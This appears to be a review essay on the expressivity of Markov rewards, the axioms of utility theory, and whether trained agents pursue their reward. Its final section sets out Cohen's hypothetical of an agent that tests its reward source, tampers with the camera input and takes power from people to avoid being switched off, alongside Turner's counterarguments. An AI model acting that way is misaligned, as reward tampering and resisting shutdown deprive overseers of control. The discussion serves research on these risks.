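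Several separate Markov rewards can express tasks that a single one cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, there is a vector of Markov rewards that picks out that set. For the cleaning robot, one reward could count vacuuming and the other mopping, and the task could require at least one of each per round. The acceptable policies score (1, 1), and the others score (2, 0) or (0, 2).

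The second class of tasks involves risk. An agent that maximises expected reward prefers a coin toss between 11 and nothing, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5. To make it more cautious, Alice might want it to maximise the expected square root of its return. It would then choose the certain 5, since √5 = 2.24 and half of √11 is only 1.66. But if it had already collected 100, it would take the gamble, because √105 = 10.25 and the average of √111 and √100 is 10.27. The right choice depends on what the agent has already earned, and a Markov reward can't depend on that unless the state records it.

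Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, one return is a fixed positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Such a change does not affect an agent's attitude to risk. Keramati and Gutkin's hungry animal could avoid gambles with food because its state included its energy level.

Environments in which each state can be reached in only one way are an exception, because the designer can infer the whole history from the state and choose the final rewards to match. Skalse and Abate reply that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the reward would produce different behaviour in any other environment.

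The third class is *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". The robot doesn't have to go back, but it must not walk through a door that locks behind it. In any one building, Alice can write an ordinary reward for this by listing every place with no way back and penalizing each one. But the list will be wrong in a building with different locks. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward expresses a genuinely modal task in every environment. They object to making a new list each time because reinforcement learning is meant for environments that the designer doesn't know in advance.

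This is a good objection to a reward written beforehand, but an agent could learn which doors lock and calculate the penalty itself. An agent that maximises empowerment already does something similar, since empowerment depends on what its actions could bring about. It still maximises a single number, though nobody could have written that number down without knowing the building.

Skalse and Abate conclude that Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in these three classes. This is true of all the mathematically possible orderings, in the same sense that almost no curves are straight lines, but we can't infer from it what share of the tasks that people actually set are inexpressible.

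### Adding memory to the state

The cleaning robot needs to remember only which job it did in the kitchen. If its state in the office includes that, Alice can give it a reward of 1 for doing the other job. That reward is Markov, and only the acceptable behaviour earns it on every round. The robot in the loop needs to remember only which way it was going.

Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply. They answer that they take the states as given, and that a reward based on history raises the question of whether the states should change too. Taking the states as given is reasonable for a theorem about Markov rewards, but in practice a designer usually has some say in what the state records. The cleaning example therefore shows that a particular description of the world lacks information the task requires, not that the owner's goal can't be a reward.

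Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a systematic way to add such memory. A *reward machine* has a finite number of states of its own, and events in the environment move it from one to another. In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations:

1. The machine starts in state 0 and stays there until the robot picks up coffee, which moves the machine to state 1.
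2. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in state 1, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends.
3. If the robot steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward.

The robot earns 1 for arriving at the office if it fetched coffee first and 0 otherwise, so the reward is Markov in the pair (position, machine state) but not in position alone. A standard algorithm can learn a value for each action in each pair, and any guarantee that it finds the best policy still holds.

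Tracking the machine's state makes the learning problem larger. A building with 100 squares has 200 pairs of square and machine state if the machine has two states, and 1,000 if it has ten. Toro Icarte and colleagues reduce the extra learning by working out, after every step, what would have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states. A robot that wanders into the office without coffee therefore also learns how to get there when it has coffee.

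A reward machine with eleven states can count to ten cans, but no reward machine can count without limit. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines to tasks that need counting. An ordinary reward machine also gives a fixed reward for each event, so it can't represent noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner whose ore varies in purity and price. Someone also has to write the machine, although *RM-VLM* (2026) describes a way to build one from a plain-language task description.

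Relying on memory becomes less practical when a task depends on the whole history. With 5 actions there are almost 10 million possible sequences of 10 actions, and a learner will see very few of them more than once. The risk-averse agent needs only a running total, but *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out that the number of possible totals also generally grows exponentially with the number of steps. But if every reward is a whole number from 0 to 10 and there is no discounting, 100 steps can produce only 1,001 different totals.

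*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that researchers have valued Markov rewards largely because they are convenient to compute with. Many algorithms calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, which works only if the state contains everything that affects future states and rewards. Adding memory to the state keeps these algorithms usable in principle, but they are practical only if the memory is small.

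### Other ways to state a goal

Alice could also stop using discounted rewards. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating a goal. For each pair, they proved whether one can produce every ordering of policies that the other can. These are some of the limits they found, with everyday examples:

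| Way of stating the goal | Score of a policy | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward or reward machine | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Get there eventually, however long it takes |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a statement about the whole run is true | Rank three fixed routes as good, better and best |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Cause less damage in the first hour |
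| Any function of the trajectory | Expected score of the trajectory | Succeed at least half the time, with no credit for more |

*Linear temporal logic* builds statements from words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and can easily express the first goal in the table. A robot that sets off for the door with probability p each minute will eventually get there if p is above 0, but never if p is 0. Under this goal, p = 0.001 is therefore as good as p = 1, and both are better than p = 0. A discounted reward can't jump like this between p = 0 and every p above it, because a tiny change in a policy makes only a tiny change in the policy's value. If arriving at once is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, then p = 0.001 is worth about 0.01.

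But a logical statement is either true or false of a given run, so it can't give three fixed routes in a predictable world three different ranks. The long-run average can rank the routes, but it isn't affected by anything that happens only during the first hour, or even the first year.

Memory doesn't help with the last goal in the table. A bus company might want its buses to be on time at least half the time and not care about doing better. If p is the probability that a bus is on time, the expected score is p times the score for being on time plus 1 − p times the score for being late. This either keeps rising as p rises or never rises, so it can't level off at one half. Adding a complete record of one journey to the state doesn't change this, because the record doesn't contain the probability that other journeys are on time. The axioms of rational preference bear on whether such a goal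 is reasonable.

Subramani and colleagues consider only policies that depend solely on the current state of the environment. A reward machine can therefore use its memory to calculate the reward, but the agent can't use that memory to choose its actions. This restriction lets them compare all 17 methods on the same terms, but it leaves out much of what memory is useful for. They report that many, but not all, of their results also hold for agents with memory.

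Some of the methods are far more expressive than reward machines, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general. One uses a vector of rewards and can need a separate reward for every possible transition, or 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 rewards in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. Subramani and colleagues advise designers to choose a method that suits the task.

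### Does this count against "Reward is enough"?

These theorems are about the reward hypothesis, which is false if the reward has to be Markov and the states are fixed. Many of the counterexamples disappear if the state can include memory. The remaining ones include goals about probabilities across many runs and about what could have happened.

The theorems limit which tasks Alice can express with a Markov reward. They don't directly address whether maximising reward produces intelligence, since one suitable reward would be enough for that. Bob is already a perfect maximiser in all of these proofs, and making him more intelligent wouldn't help, because vacuuming both rooms would still earn as much reward as doing each job once.

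An agent can learn a behaviour that its designer couldn't have rewarded directly. For example, suppose the can-collecting robot is in the loop and remembers which cells it has cleared. If new cans take a while to appear, it will do best to keep going in whichever direction it started, because there is nothing to collect behind it.

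## 2019 to 2024: the axioms a goal must satisfy to be a reward

Some tasks have no Markov reward. Between 2019 and 2023 a few researchers worked out what the other tasks have in common, starting from a theorem in economics. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had shown which preferences amount to maximising the average of some number. If a goal is a ranking of possible histories, their theorem and one further condition, about time, describe exactly which goals a Markov reward can express.

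### Four axioms about gambles

Suppose Maria can spend Saturday at the beach, at the cinema or doing housework, and likes them in that order. If it rains at the beach she will come home and do housework, so setting off for the beach is a gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern preferences between gambles:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, Maria prefers one of them or is indifferent.
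- *Transitivity*: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: if she prefers the beach to the cinema, she also prefers "beach on heads, housework on tails" to "cinema on heads, housework on tails". The same holds for a biased coin, and for anything else she might get on tails.
- *Continuity*: there is some chance of sun at which she is indifferent between setting off for the beach and going to the cinema.

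Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) defend independence in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by imagining that the coin has landed but nobody has looked at it. If it shows tails, Maria's choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, she would rather have chosen the beach. So it seems reasonable to choose the beach before looking.

The theorem is that Maria's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which ranking gambles by expected utility gives the same order as her preferences. To build the function, we can assign the beach a utility of 1 and housework 0. If Maria is indifferent between the cinema and a 60% chance of sun, the cinema gets 0.6. A coin toss between the cinema and housework then has an expected utility of 0.3, so she should like it as much as a 30% chance of sun.

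The zero and the unit of the reward scale are arbitrary. If the beach had a reward of 50 and housework 10, the cinema would have 34, and the ranking of gambles would stay the same. This is why *The syntax and semantics of goals* treats rewards as notation that gets its meaning from the preferences it represents.

### Preferences that depend on the past

In reinforcement learning, an outcome is a whole history. The theorem gives every history a utility, and we can turn this into a reward by rewarding the agent for each rise in utility. That reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, because the four axioms don't connect the utility of one history to that of another. For example, Maria may want to go to the cinema on Sunday if she spent Saturday at the beach, and to the beach if she spent Saturday at the cinema. Her preferences are rational, but we can't tell what she wants just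 from knowing that it is Sunday morning.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, added three axioms to the original four. The most important is *dynamic consistency*: if an agent prefers one plan for tomorrow to another today, it still prefers that plan once it has taken today's action. Pitis ranked pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of finished histories, and assumed that earlier events do not affect the ranking. It follows that the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a policy has the form

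U(s, a, then policy) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(next state, policy)]

Pitis's axioms lead to a discounted reward in which the discount Γ can differ between states and actions. A reward with a fixed discount factor can't express every ranking that the axioms allow. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path is worth 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up.

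Suppose that from the middle path, jumping at once is worth 80 and jumping a step later is worth 70. With a fixed discount of γ = 0.9, the reward for the extra step must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying on the middle path forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Suppose also that from the high path, starting down at once is worth 70 and starting a step later is worth 60. By the same calculation, staying on the high path forever is worth −30. With these numbers, the middle path now beats the high one by 10 whatever the value of γ. Letting the discount vary solves the problem. A reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 on the middle path, with a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5 on the high path, reproduce all the numbers.

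Pitis also proves that there is always a reward with a fixed discount that has the same best policy as the original preferences and gives it the same value. In the cliff example, that policy is to get down to the low path as fast as possible. The reward may still rank the other policies incorrectly, which matters because a real learner may never find the best one.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh simplified the approach by ranking histories and adding a single axiom, *memorylessness*. It requires that putting the same beginning in front of two possible futures doesn't change which is better. Maria's Sunday preferences violate it. With this axiom, a goal needs only two numbers for each transition, a reward and a multiplier for everything that comes afterwards. A stronger axiom, *additivity*, makes every multiplier 1, so a history's utility is the sum of its rewards. An even stronger axiom requires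 that only the starting and final states matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

### The fifth axiom

In their 2023 paper, Bowling and colleagues replaced these conditions with one axiom that covers discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. Let t be a single step, such as an hour's train ride, and let A and B be two things that could follow it. Write t·A for the train ride followed by A. *Temporal γ-indifference* requires Maria to be indifferent between these two gambles:

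- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), otherwise A

With γ = 1 both are coin tosses. Each gives her an even chance of A or B and an even chance of the train ride, and the only difference is whether the ride comes before A or before B. The axiom requires her not to care. With γ = ½ the probabilities are two thirds and one third. In terms of utility, the axiom means that

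u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

so putting t first shrinks the difference between A and B to a fraction γ(t) of what it was. The fraction can depend on t but not on A or B, and it has to lie between 0 and 1.

The rest takes one line. Let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Then for any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

By the *Markov Reward Theorem*, a preference relation satisfies the four original axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some reward r(t) and discount γ(t), both depending only on the latest step, give an expected discounted sum that ranks all gambles over histories in the same order as the relation. When γ is constant, this sum is the ordinary return.

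The discount is therefore part of the goal, so a designer who picks γ = 0.99 to make learning stable is also choosing part of what the agent should pursue. Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to additivity when every γ(t) is 1, and to memorylessness when γ(t) can be any nonnegative number.

Pitis allows discounts above 1 as long as they average out in the long run. The usual objection is that repeating a step with a discount above 1 forever would give some histories infinite utility. Pitis replies that such a history may be impossible, and that it makes no sense for a chess program to evaluate the same opening move played over and over. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to any environment, so their preferences must rank every sequence of observations and actions, including ones that could never occur.

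### One tablet, exactly once

Suppose a care robot should give a patient exactly one tablet. Let t be the step of giving a tablet. One tablet is worth 1, so u(t) = r(t) = 1. Two tablets are worth nothing, so u(t·t) = 0. The recursion requires

0 = 1 + γ(t) × 1

which gives γ(t) = −1. The theorem doesn't allow a negative discount, and it wouldn't help anyway. With γ(t) = −1, the utility of three tablets would be 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1, so the robot would be as happy to give three tablets as one.

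The care robot's goal breaks the fifth axiom because giving a tablet is good when the patient has had none and bad afterwards. Bowling and colleagues point out that the goal of vacuuming one room and mopping the other breaks it too. Memory solves the problem in both cases. If the care robot's state records how many tablets the patient has had, the first can earn a reward of 1, the second −1 and any others 0. The total reward is then 1 for one tablet and 0 for any larger number.

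So breaking the fifth axiom usually means the description of each step leaves something out. Breaking one of the first four is more serious, because then even a reward that depends on the complete history can't express the goal as an expected sum.

### Subjective and objective goals

Bowling and colleagues prove the theorem for two settings. With *subjective goals*, the preferences are over what the agent observes and does, so the agent can compute the reward from its own experience. With *objective goals*, the preferences are over what a designer observes, so the designer computes the reward, applies the discount and sends the agent the result. "Objective" here means only that the preferences belong to an outside observer, so an objective goal can still be arbitrary.

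The second setting is more flexible because the designer may see or remember more than the agent does. A nurse who keeps a chart can reward a forgetful robot correctly for the first tablet. But the robot may not be able to learn from these rewards, because it will see the same action sometimes earn 1 and sometimes −1.

The distinction does not show whether an agent has goals of its own, because the theorem establishes only when a reward can express somebody's preferences, not whose preferences they are. Bowling and colleagues describe the subjective case as one in which the agent that maximises the reward also holds the preferences. But they assume this in setting up the problem, and the mathematics would be the same if somebody else held preferences over the agent's observations. The can-collecting robot can count cans with its own camera, so its reward is computable from what it observes,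 but the manager is still the one who wants a tidy office. Conversely, a woman who wants her grandchildren to be happy after her death will never observe whether they are, yet the goal is clearly hers.

### Completeness: options that nobody can rank

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, as quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation (2026)*. He thought that, like the other axioms, it describes people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as an ideal.

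Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to find them incomparable. *AI Agents and Hard Choices (2025)* uses a *small-improvement test* to distinguish the two. Suppose Maria has no preference between a bag of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bag of 1 apple and 7 oranges. If she is indifferent, adding an apple to the first bag will make her prefer it. If she still has no preference, she was not indifferent, and her preferences are incomplete.

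In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues conclude that a reward can encode only goals free of both *incomparability*, where neither of two options is better and they are not equally good, and *incommensurability*, where two values have no common unit of measurement. They borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's observation that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length. Happiness and justice might be incomparable in the same way, and it is hard to see what unit would measure both a walk on the beach and eating breakfast.

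The conclusion is right, but completeness alone only rules out options that can't be compared. Lexicographic preferences, such as safety before speed, are complete, yet no gain in speed can make up for a loss of safety. The single scale comes from all four axioms together.

Without completeness, a family of utility functions can often still represent an agent's preferences. The agent prefers one option to another only if every function in the family ranks it higher. Suppose Maria is sure only that an apple is worth between half an orange and two oranges, and she compares a bag of three apples and four oranges with a bag of one apple and seven oranges. At the lower value, the first bag is worth 5.5 oranges and the second 7.5. At the higher value, they are worth 10 and 9. Neither bag is worth more at both values, so she has no preference, and adding an apple to the first bag doesn't change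 that.

A designer can always pick one function from the family and use it as the reward, but the agent will then have definite preferences on questions the designer had left open. Something similar happens when developers ask people which of two language model answers is better. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)*, people generally have to choose one and can't say that the answers are not comparable, so the data contain preferences that those people didn't have.

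An agent can sometimes resolve such a dilemma without deciding how much of one value to trade for another. *Learning the Value of Value Learning (2025)* describes an agent committed to both compassion and honesty. If the agent examines its options more closely, it may find a version of one that serves both values better, such as a truthful answer that is also kinder than the evasive one. The agent needs no weights to make that comparison, so thinking further about its values can be worthwhile even if it never learns to trade them off.

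Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness fails for living things in general. Grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and evolution has no single scale on which to rank them, so Hamidi and Deacon think that no scalar reward can represent what evolution does. This is plausible as a claim about evolution, but it doesn't follow that an individual grasshopper has incomplete preferences, because a grasshopper only has to rank the things it can do.

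### Continuity: absolute priorities

Continuity fails when one thing matters infinitely more than another. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop continuity and keep the other three axioms, expected utility still works, but each utility is a list of numbers in strict order of priority.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extended this to reinforcement learning. Their *Safety First* axiom makes any gamble with any chance of one catastrophic outcome worse than every gamble without it. The utility then needs exactly two entries. It is (−1, 0) for the catastrophe and (0, u) for a safe outcome with ordinary utility u. The agent first maximises the probability of safety and considers u only among equally safe options.

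Dropping continuity changes little else. With memorylessness, the recursion u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) still holds, except that r is now a list and γ a matrix. If the agent discounts every entry in the list, there is still a policy that never chooses at random and is best from every starting state.

It is less clear whether absolute priorities are reasonable. People who say that nothing matters more than their lives still accept the small risk of driving to the shop for chocolate. An agent that put safety first would give up a million units of its second objective to raise its chance of safety from 99.9% to 99.9001%. In the real world, almost every action slightly changes the risk of disaster, so the second objective would hardly ever influence what the agent did. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice. Their theory fits best where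 the designer can make many options exactly equally safe, for instance by confining a program to a sealed test environment.

### Independence: risk and fairness

Like the hungry animal that avoids gambles with food, Maria can dislike risk and still maximise expected utility. Independence instead rules out caring about the shape of a gamble over and above the utility of its possible outcomes.

*Three Dogmas* cites a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. One version has two choices:

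1. €3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of €4,000
2. A 25% chance of €3,000, or a 20% chance of €4,000

Many people take the certain €3,000 in the first choice and the 20% chance in the second. But the second choice is the first with an added 75% chance of getting nothing, whichever option they pick, so the independence axiom requires the same answer to both. These people seem to value certainty itself, and no assignment of utilities to amounts of money can reproduce both answers.

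Some designers penalise variation directly, by maximising the average return minus a multiple of its variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Suppose the odds are even and the variance is multiplied by 3. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, which scores 1, so the agent will choose 0 after receiving 1. It must remember its first reward to do this, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding that reward to the state repairs the example.

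A deeper problem is that the objective makes the agent prefer a guaranteed 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1, even though it has nothing to lose by taking the chance. A guaranteed 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed 0 scores 0, but a coin toss between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. This preference violates the independence axiom, and in this case the axiom is a better guide than the goal to what the agent should choose.

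Fairness is a harder case for the independence axiom. A father has one concert ticket and two daughters, Ana and Bea, who both want it. He is indifferent about which of them goes, but he would much rather toss a coin than choose. This preference violates independence, which implies that if "Ana goes" and "Bea goes" are equally good, any mixture of them is just as good as either.

The usual reply is that the outcomes need a fuller description. "Ana goes after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Ana goes because her father picked her", and once the two have different utilities, the father's preferences satisfy the axiom. This seems right, but the reward then has to depend on how the decision was made. If the coin comes up for Ana and the father forgets that he tossed it, he will want to toss it again. The reply may also save the axiom too easily, since one can redescribe the outcomes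 of almost any gamble until no choice counts as a violation.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) gives a related reason to doubt that preferences over finished histories should obey independence. People often judge a history partly by what could have happened. If two drivers both got home safely but one was drunk, most of us would not call their evenings equally good.

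Limits on average risk also violate independence. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its expected number of injuries to 0.1 or less. A nearby meadow offers 2 units of food and no risk. A distant forest offers 10 units and 0.2 expected injuries, which is over the limit, so the animal prefers the meadow. Now suppose a fair coin flip decides whether the animal makes its chosen trip or stays at home, where it gets no food and no injuries. Choosing the meadow now brings 1 unit of food on average. Choosing the forest brings 5, with 0.1 expected injuries, which is within the limit, so the animal now prefers the forest.

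Hamidi and Deacon see this as a general feature of biological drives, because bodily variables have lethal limits. But an animal dies when its own blood sugar falls too low, whatever the average over its possible lives. A limit on what actually happens is compatible with independence, since a reward that ends at death can express it. The preference reverses only when the limit applies to an average. An insurer with thousands of policies may well care about such an average, but it is harder to see why a single animal should. Once the coin has come up "forest", the animal is about to make the same trip it would have refused. Bowling and colleagues find it much harder to reject the principle the animal violates here, that what it should do next can't depend on pasts that never happened.

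### Objectives with different discounts

Goals can satisfy all the axioms separately and break them when combined. In an example that Pitis calls the Procrastinator's Peril, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits last. Adding the two discounted sums gives:

| Plan | Value today |
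|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

A theorem from the 1950s by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding the two values. It implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum if each objective and the combination all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is. Pitis proves that if the objectives' discounts can differ, no such combination is also dynamically consistent unless the weights can depend on the past. The problem disappears if the discounts are equal, but it can arise whenever a household robot serves two people and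 one is more patient than the other.

Multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount at every step solves this. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent only has to remember one extra number per objective.

This makes the agent consistent by requiring it to follow the first day's preferences on all later days. After ten days, play has a weight of about 0.001, even if by then the agent, or the people it works for, would value an occasional day off. Pitis thinks that no generation should have to carry out its ancestors' preferences indefinitely, and proposes gradually discounting the past as well. In one version of the example, the agent comes to value a day of play every ten days. With one setting of the discount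 on the past, it plays once, works for 14 days and then settles into the new pattern. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent, but it keeps nearly all the value of the original plan.

### Can others exploit an agent that breaks the axioms?

The traditional defence of the axioms is that breaking them leaves you worse off by your own standards. The clearest case is transitivity. If Maria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a penny for each swap to an option she prefers, and repeat the cycle until she has no money left.

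The argument for completeness depends more on how the agent chooses. Suppose Maria starts with 4 apples and 4 oranges. She has no preference between that and 1 apple and 7 oranges, so she might agree to swap. She also has no preference between her new bag and one with 3 apples and 4 oranges, so she might swap again, leaving her with one apple fewer than she started with. She can avoid this loss, and keep her incomplete preferences, by refusing any bag that is worse than one she has already given up.

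Someone who gives the popular answers to Allais's choices is open to a similar trick. Before finding out whether she is among the lucky 25%, Maria would pay a little to commit to the gamble on €4,000. If she is, she would pay again to switch to the certain €3,000. She can avoid paying twice by sticking to her original plan, but then she has to turn down an option she now prefers.

The exploitation argument does not support continuity. An agent that puts safety first might hand over everything it owns for tiny reductions in risk, but nobody has exploited it, because each purchase is worth the price by its own standards. The argument also gives no general support to the fifth axiom, which makes the reward Markov. A robot that wants to give exactly one tablet violates that axiom, but nobody can profit from the robot merely because it has this goal.

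The procrastinator shows that an agent can harm itself even without a trader. But it can avoid this the same way Maria does, by remembering what it has already done. An agent that can't remember its past has a strong reason to obey the axioms. Memory gives an agent much more freedom to violate them, but its reward may then have to depend on the past too.

Recent work has mostly studied how much of the past the state must include. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming (2025)* adds only a running total of what the agent has received so far to the state. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals*, this is enough for goals such as keeping a total within a given range. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes (2026)* instead lets an agent's attitudes to both time and risk depend on its complete history, keeps completeness and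 a form of dynamic consistency, and then looks for a smaller state that can replace the history.

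## 2022 to 2026: do trained agents pursue the reward they were trained on?

Even if Alice's goal satisfies every axiom and she writes it down as a reward, Bob may end up pursuing something else. The proofs about expression avoid this problem by assuming that Bob is a perfect maximiser, but a real learner is a network that training changes gradually. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes the network, but the network need not learn to pursue it. In the same year Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a capable enough learner would try to take control of the reward signal.

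### Reward as a cause of change

Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that includes the ones developers commonly use on language models. The agent acts and receives a reward R, and the algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters θ. In the simplest version,

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(action | state)

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action, ∇ log π is the direction that makes the action more likely, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose a robot next to some litter is equally likely to pick it up or walk past. One parameter sets the log-odds, and α = 1. If the robot picks up the litter and gets a reward of 1, its probability of doing so next time rises from 50% to 62%, and after a second success to 71%.

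R is only a multiplier in this formula, so the network need not receive it as an input or represent it. The update strengthens whatever led to the action, such as a litter detector connected to a grabbing movement. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call such a mechanism a cognitive pattern, and take the litter example from Turner.

Suppose a person delivers the reward by pressing a button, and the robot finds this out. Turner sees no reason why the robot must grab the button, since past rewards strengthened its responses to litter, not to buttons. If it has come to care about clean streets, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and ignore litter. People can likewise turn down a drug that they know would be intensely rewarding.

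One objection is that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for getting anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a door, and the door is the only red thing around, then training favours seeking reward, doors and red things equally. Some theorems also guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they generally require it to keep trying every action in every state, which no real robot could survive.

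### An agent that investigates its reward

Cohen explains the opposing argument in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. His example is a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced: its reward is the number on the box, or its reward is the number the camera records.

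The agent can test whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera sees by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It gets a reward of 1, so the reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent's best plan is then to keep a high number in front of the camera forever. People would want to switch off an agent that did this, so Cohen thinks it would have to take power from them first. Wording the goal better wouldn't help, because the box already shows exactly what we want.

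The test is worthwhile only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, the agent gives up one step's reward to run the test, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that fooling the camera would earn 1 per step. The test then brings an average gain of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for each later step, so without discounting it is worthwhile if more than 15 steps remain. The total gain is 0.36 with a discount factor of 0.9, which is less than the 0.6 given up, and 3.96 with a discount factor of 0.99, which is more.

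The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it sees the value of testing them.
3. It doesn't start out overwhelmingly confident that the reward comes from the box.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. Some course of action would give it secure control of its reward.
6. It can outwit people who try to stop it.

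Cohen doesn't think these assumptions always hold. A chess program would probably fail the third, because the theory that winning produces reward is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games. An agent that optimizes only its next few rewards fails the fourth, and Cohen has designed one that fails the second.

The designers can't easily make the third assumption fail through training alone. They could cover the camera during training and press a button that means "ignore this reward", but the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera records unless someone presses the button.

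In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) had already described this as an incentive to gain arbitrary power. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had also studied when an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward process, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*.

### Where the arguments part

Cohen starts with an agent that learns how its actions lead to reward and picks the actions that bring the most. Turner agrees that an agent built to do exactly that would take control of the reward signal, but doubts that training a network usually produces such an agent. One of the podcast's hosts compares Turner's picture to a breeder who picks the best of ten dogs in each litter and never hands out a treat, so the dogs get better at the task without learning to want treats.

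Cohen answers that an agent needs more than habits to handle new tasks. Suppose it plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what earns points, so it must treat something it observes, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. It can then interfere with that observation. Cohen also finds it implausible that an agent could become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it.

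This is a good reason to expect capable agents to pay attention to their scores, but not necessarily to care about them. A student can use marks to learn what makes a good essay and still want to write good essays rather than get good marks. In Cohen's terms, that student is so confident that marks stand for quality that they never test the other hypothesis. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the third assumption, and so about what the learner already believes and wants when it first understands how its reward works.

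Turner and Cohen also disagree about what evolution shows. It selected for descendants, yet most people care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible. Turner takes this as proof that selection for something need not produce a desire for it. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and works only on lives people actually lived, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations.

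In 2022, Turner expected an agent to acquire other goals long before it understood reward, as children do. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner concedes this point in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* and now considers reward-seeking more likely, though still not a consequence of the definition of reinforcement learning.

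### The coin at the end of the level

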